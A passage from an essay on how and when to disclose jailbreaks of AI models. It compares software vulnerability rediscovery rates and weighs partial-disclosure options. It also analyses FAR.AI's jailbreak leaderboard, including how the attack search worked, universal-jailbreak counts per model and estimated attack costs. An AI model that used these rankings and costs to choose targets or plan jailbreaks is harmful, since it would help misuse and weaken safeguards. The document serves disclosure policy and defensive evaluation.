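At an invented rate of 0.01 per day, the chance is 26% after 30 days and 59% after 90.

On these figures, there is still a 74% chance after 30 days that nobody else has found the weakness, and publishing the method would reveal it to others. A high rate of rediscovery is a good reason to hurry the fix and warn users. It justifies publishing the method only if doing so speeds up the fix or helps people protect themselves in some other way.

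Measured rates for software are lower. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 exploits from a private group of researchers, all for unpatched vulnerabilities and covering the years 2002 to 2016. Outsiders discovered and disclosed 0.87% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile in a typical 90-day period, 5.76% in a typical year, and 40% over the full 14 years.

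Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. For both of those products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. (An earlier version of the paper gave rates about three percentage points higher for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software had generated automatically.)

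Converting these results into daily rates shows how well the simple model fits:

| Basis for the rate | Rate per day | Within 30 days | Within 90 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 0.01 | 26% | 59% | 97% |
| Ablon and Bogart, one-year figure | 0.00016 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| Herr and colleagues, Android, first month | 0.0047 | 13% | 34% | 82% |

The model fits the first study only roughly, since it predicts 1.5% for 90 days and the measured figure was 0.87%. It fits Android badly, since a constant rate would reach 34% in 90 days and the total was only 21.9%. Rediscovery must therefore have slowed sharply after the first month, probably because people find the easy bugs first and stop reporting a bug once the vendor has fixed it.

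Different people can also discover the same flaw at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years before a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

Both studies probably miss some rediscoveries. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out to The Intercept (2017) that the first study counted only vulnerabilities that became public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about those that criminals and other governments find and keep secret. The second study has the same limitation because it relied on reports to vendors. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also notes that the first dataset is small and may not be typical.

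AI may have made these measurements out of date. When Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines in November 2026, it said that if one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Attackers are also automating the search. Google's threat researchers reported the same day that they had found an exposed server with an attackers' tool for discovering vulnerabilities and weaponizing them.

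Anthropic's claim is plausible but doesn't give a new rate. To reach 0.01 per day, discovery would have to be about 60 times as fast as in Ablon and Bogart's data, but only about twice as fast as in Android's first month. The surge in duplicate reports to Google's bug bounty also suggests more rediscovery. But the total number of reports has presumably grown too, so the proportion of bugs that several people find may have risen much less.

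All these figures are for software bugs. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need the jailbreak a researcher found, because any other with the same effect will do. Ablon and Bogart suggest that their rates are low because software may similarly contain so many vulnerabilities that two people rarely find the same one. In that case, neither fixing a vulnerability nor keeping it secret protects users much, because attackers can use another.

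### When there is no complete fix

With ordinary software, a finder can usually wait for a patch before publishing the method. Anthropic said in its March 2026 policy that it aimed to share details of a bug after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. Many AI weaknesses may never get a complete patch, because the developer can only make the attack less likely to work.

Some software has this problem too. Ablon and Bogart call a vulnerability "immortal" if it will stay in a product forever because the vendor no longer maintains the code. By that definition, a jailbreak of an open-weight model is immortal in every copy people have already downloaded.

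A finder who waits for a complete fix might never publish, while one who follows a fixed deadline might publish an attack that still works. It makes more sense to set separate dates for disclosing the basic facts and the attack method. For example, a researcher and developer could agree to announce the discovery of a serious jailbreak and describe its effect after 30 days, whether or not the developer had fixed it, and decide later whether to publish the technique.

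How much to publish about a weakness, and when, should depend on how much harm the technique could still do. If it only makes a chatbot swear, publishing it after 90 days would do little damage even if it still works. But a technique that gets a model to help with a biological weapon isn't safe to publish even if the developer has cut its success rate to 1% per attempt. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. Even if the original prompt no longer works at all, publishing it may be unsafe if close variants still work.

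A developer can usually announce that it has repaired a hosted model without revealing much about the weakness. Software vendors reveal more when they release a patch, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* explains that AI models are very good at working backwards from a patch to a working exploit. When a model runs on the developer's servers, attackers can only test how it behaves, so they may notice that a prompt has stopped working but can't see what changed.

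### How much detail to publish

A finder can reveal a little or a lot:

| What the finder publishes | Who gains | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| A weakness exists | Customers know to be careful, and other developers know to check their models | Very little, since most models probably have some weakness |
| Its severity | Customers and regulators can decide how urgently to act | Whether the weakness is worth looking for |
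| The harm area, such as biology or hacking | People responsible for that area can prepare | Which kinds of request to try |
| The time to fix it | Buyers can compare developers | After the repair, how slow the developer may be next time. Before it, how long the attack may keep working |
| The general class of technique | Other developers can test for it and build defences | Where to search, possibly for several generations of models |
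| A working example | Developers can reproduce the fault, and researchers can check the claim | Everything needed to use it until the developer blocks it |

Finders can normally publish a weakness's existence, severity and area of harm soon after telling the developer. This tells attackers little, because they already assume that most models have weaknesses, but it informs customers who may have believed the developer's claims. AISI publishes about this much for universal jailbreaks, along with how long its testers needed to find them. The time needed for a fix is best published only after the weakness has been repaired.

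Even brief descriptions can reveal too much in combination. Suppose the finder of a universal biology jailbreak announces that one person found it in two hours and that it works only in the mobile app. An attacker would learn that the search is quick and where to start. Customers need to know which products are affected, so the finder may have to leave out the time.

The class of technique is the hardest detail to decide whether to publish, because it is useful to both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* calls for an intermediate approach, in which model developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Developers can then build defences without the information becoming public. But academics and small companies outside the group can't use the information, and critics made much the same complaint about Mythos.

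Very few people need a working example of a weakness. The developer needs one to reproduce the fault, and an outside expert may need one to check whether the developer rated the fault's severity fairly. Both can get it privately. A hospital that uses the model gains almost nothing from seeing the prompt that triggers the fault, because it can't retrain the model.

A finder can also prove that they knew about a weakness on a certain date, without revealing anything about it, by publishing a hash of the finding. A hash is a string of characters that a computer calculates from a text. Changing one letter produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the string to the text. Anthropic publishes one for each vulnerability on its public dashboard of software vulnerabilities found by Claude. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the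 hash and confirm that it matches the published one. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says the hashes use a method called SHA-3-512.

A researcher could use the same technique for jailbreaks by publishing a hash of her description on the day she reports one, so that the developer couldn't later claim to have found it first. The hash doesn't prove that the jailbreak works or is serious. The description also needs to include some random characters, or an attacker could guess short descriptions and check each one against the hash. If the jailbreak never becomes safe to publish, only people with private access to the description could confirm that it matches the hash.

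### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard, released on 29 July 2026, shows how much a tester can publish without giving anyone a working attack. It covers requests for help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the test requests for at least one of them.

Its software put together 1,000 attacks at random from the collection of techniques. An experienced tester chose the combinations for another 500. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on 8 requests per area, and dropped it for that model and area if it failed on more than half. The survivors faced 24 new requests, again with a pass mark of 50%. Those that passed then faced the full set of 72, and needed to succeed on 54. Timm and colleagues give these results:

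| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

About one in 16 random attacks on Grok was a universal jailbreak. Keeping any one of them secret would do little to stop an attacker with a similar toolkit, who could soon find another. A universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would save an attacker far more work, so the case for keeping its details private is much stronger.

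Knowing the class of technique can also be valuable. FAR.AI built its attacks around 23 main techniques, which the random search used about equally often. Suppose only one of them worked on a certain model, and finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost $14,000. Someone who knew which technique to use could expect to spend only about $600.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may still be vulnerable despite the zeros. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that at most about 0.3% of all such attacks would. But the toolkit can produce more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% would be more than 300,000 working attacks. FAR.AI also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's answers. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before its release, though with far more access.

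The counts are also uncertain. Software judged whether each answer was harmful, and human experts checked a sample of 600. In biology, the software missed 33% of the answers that the experts considered successful jailbreaks. If the misses were evenly spread, a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would be recorded as working on only about 48, and wouldn't count as universal. The expert attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for the previous version, Grok 4.3, and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 may have improved less than these figures suggest. Timm and colleagues say the errors don't affect the comparison between models, which seems right for differences as large as those in the table.

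The tests also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, or how much they would help an attacker who had other tools. The leaderboard therefore measures how easily safeguards fail, and a severity scale based on capability gain could rate some of these jailbreaks very low. The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show what a criminal would pay.

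FAR.AI produced two versions of its technical report. The public version describes the general kinds of technique, the test procedure and the results, and includes shortened examples of harmful answers. It leaves out details that might help someone repeat the attacks. The companies received the full version before publication. Governments, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and "established security researchers" can request it by giving their name, organisation and intended use. A student or someone new to the field might not qualify, even though FAR.AI took many of the techniques from informal online communities.

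### Does a ranking help attackers choose a target?

Attackers can use a public ranking to choose which model to try. FAR.AI itself warns that terrorists refused by one model could "shop around" for another. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this as a race in which an attacker may give up or attract attention before finding a vulnerable model. A ranking shortens the search, which especially helps attackers with little skill who might otherwise have stopped after a few refusals. FAR.AI also published costs for each area, including $24 for hacking with Grok, so attackers can see which kinds of request are likely to succeed.

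The timing makes this worse. FAR.AI's results date from the week of Monday 13 July, and it published them on 29 July. That gave the companies at most 16 days, compared with the 30 that Project Zero and Anthropic plan to allow for serious software bugs. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year to develop, so xAI and Google could hardly have matched them in two weeks.

FAR.AI replies that attackers can already find many of the techniques with about fifteen minutes of searching, and that every weakness in its tests has a known defence. It wants to use the ranking to press developers to adopt those defences. It also suggests that governments could buy only AI systems that meet its minimum standard, or use the results to decide which models to test more closely.

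The ranking probably helps defenders more than attackers. An attacker can try the same request on four chatbots in an afternoon, so the ranking saves little time. A hospital choosing between the four can't realistically run 1,500 attacks on each, and without the ranking it would have to rely on the developers' claims. The case for publishing the costs in each area is weaker, because they help attackers focus their efforts and matter to fewer buyers. FAR.AI could have published the overall ranking first and the breakdown a month or two later, giving the companies time to add some basic filters.

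This judgement depends partly on whether the pressure works. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard whenever a developer releases a major new model, so later editions will show whether Grok and Gemini become harder to jailbreak. If they do, it will be hard to tell how much the ranking contributed, because both companies had other reasons to strengthen their safeguards.
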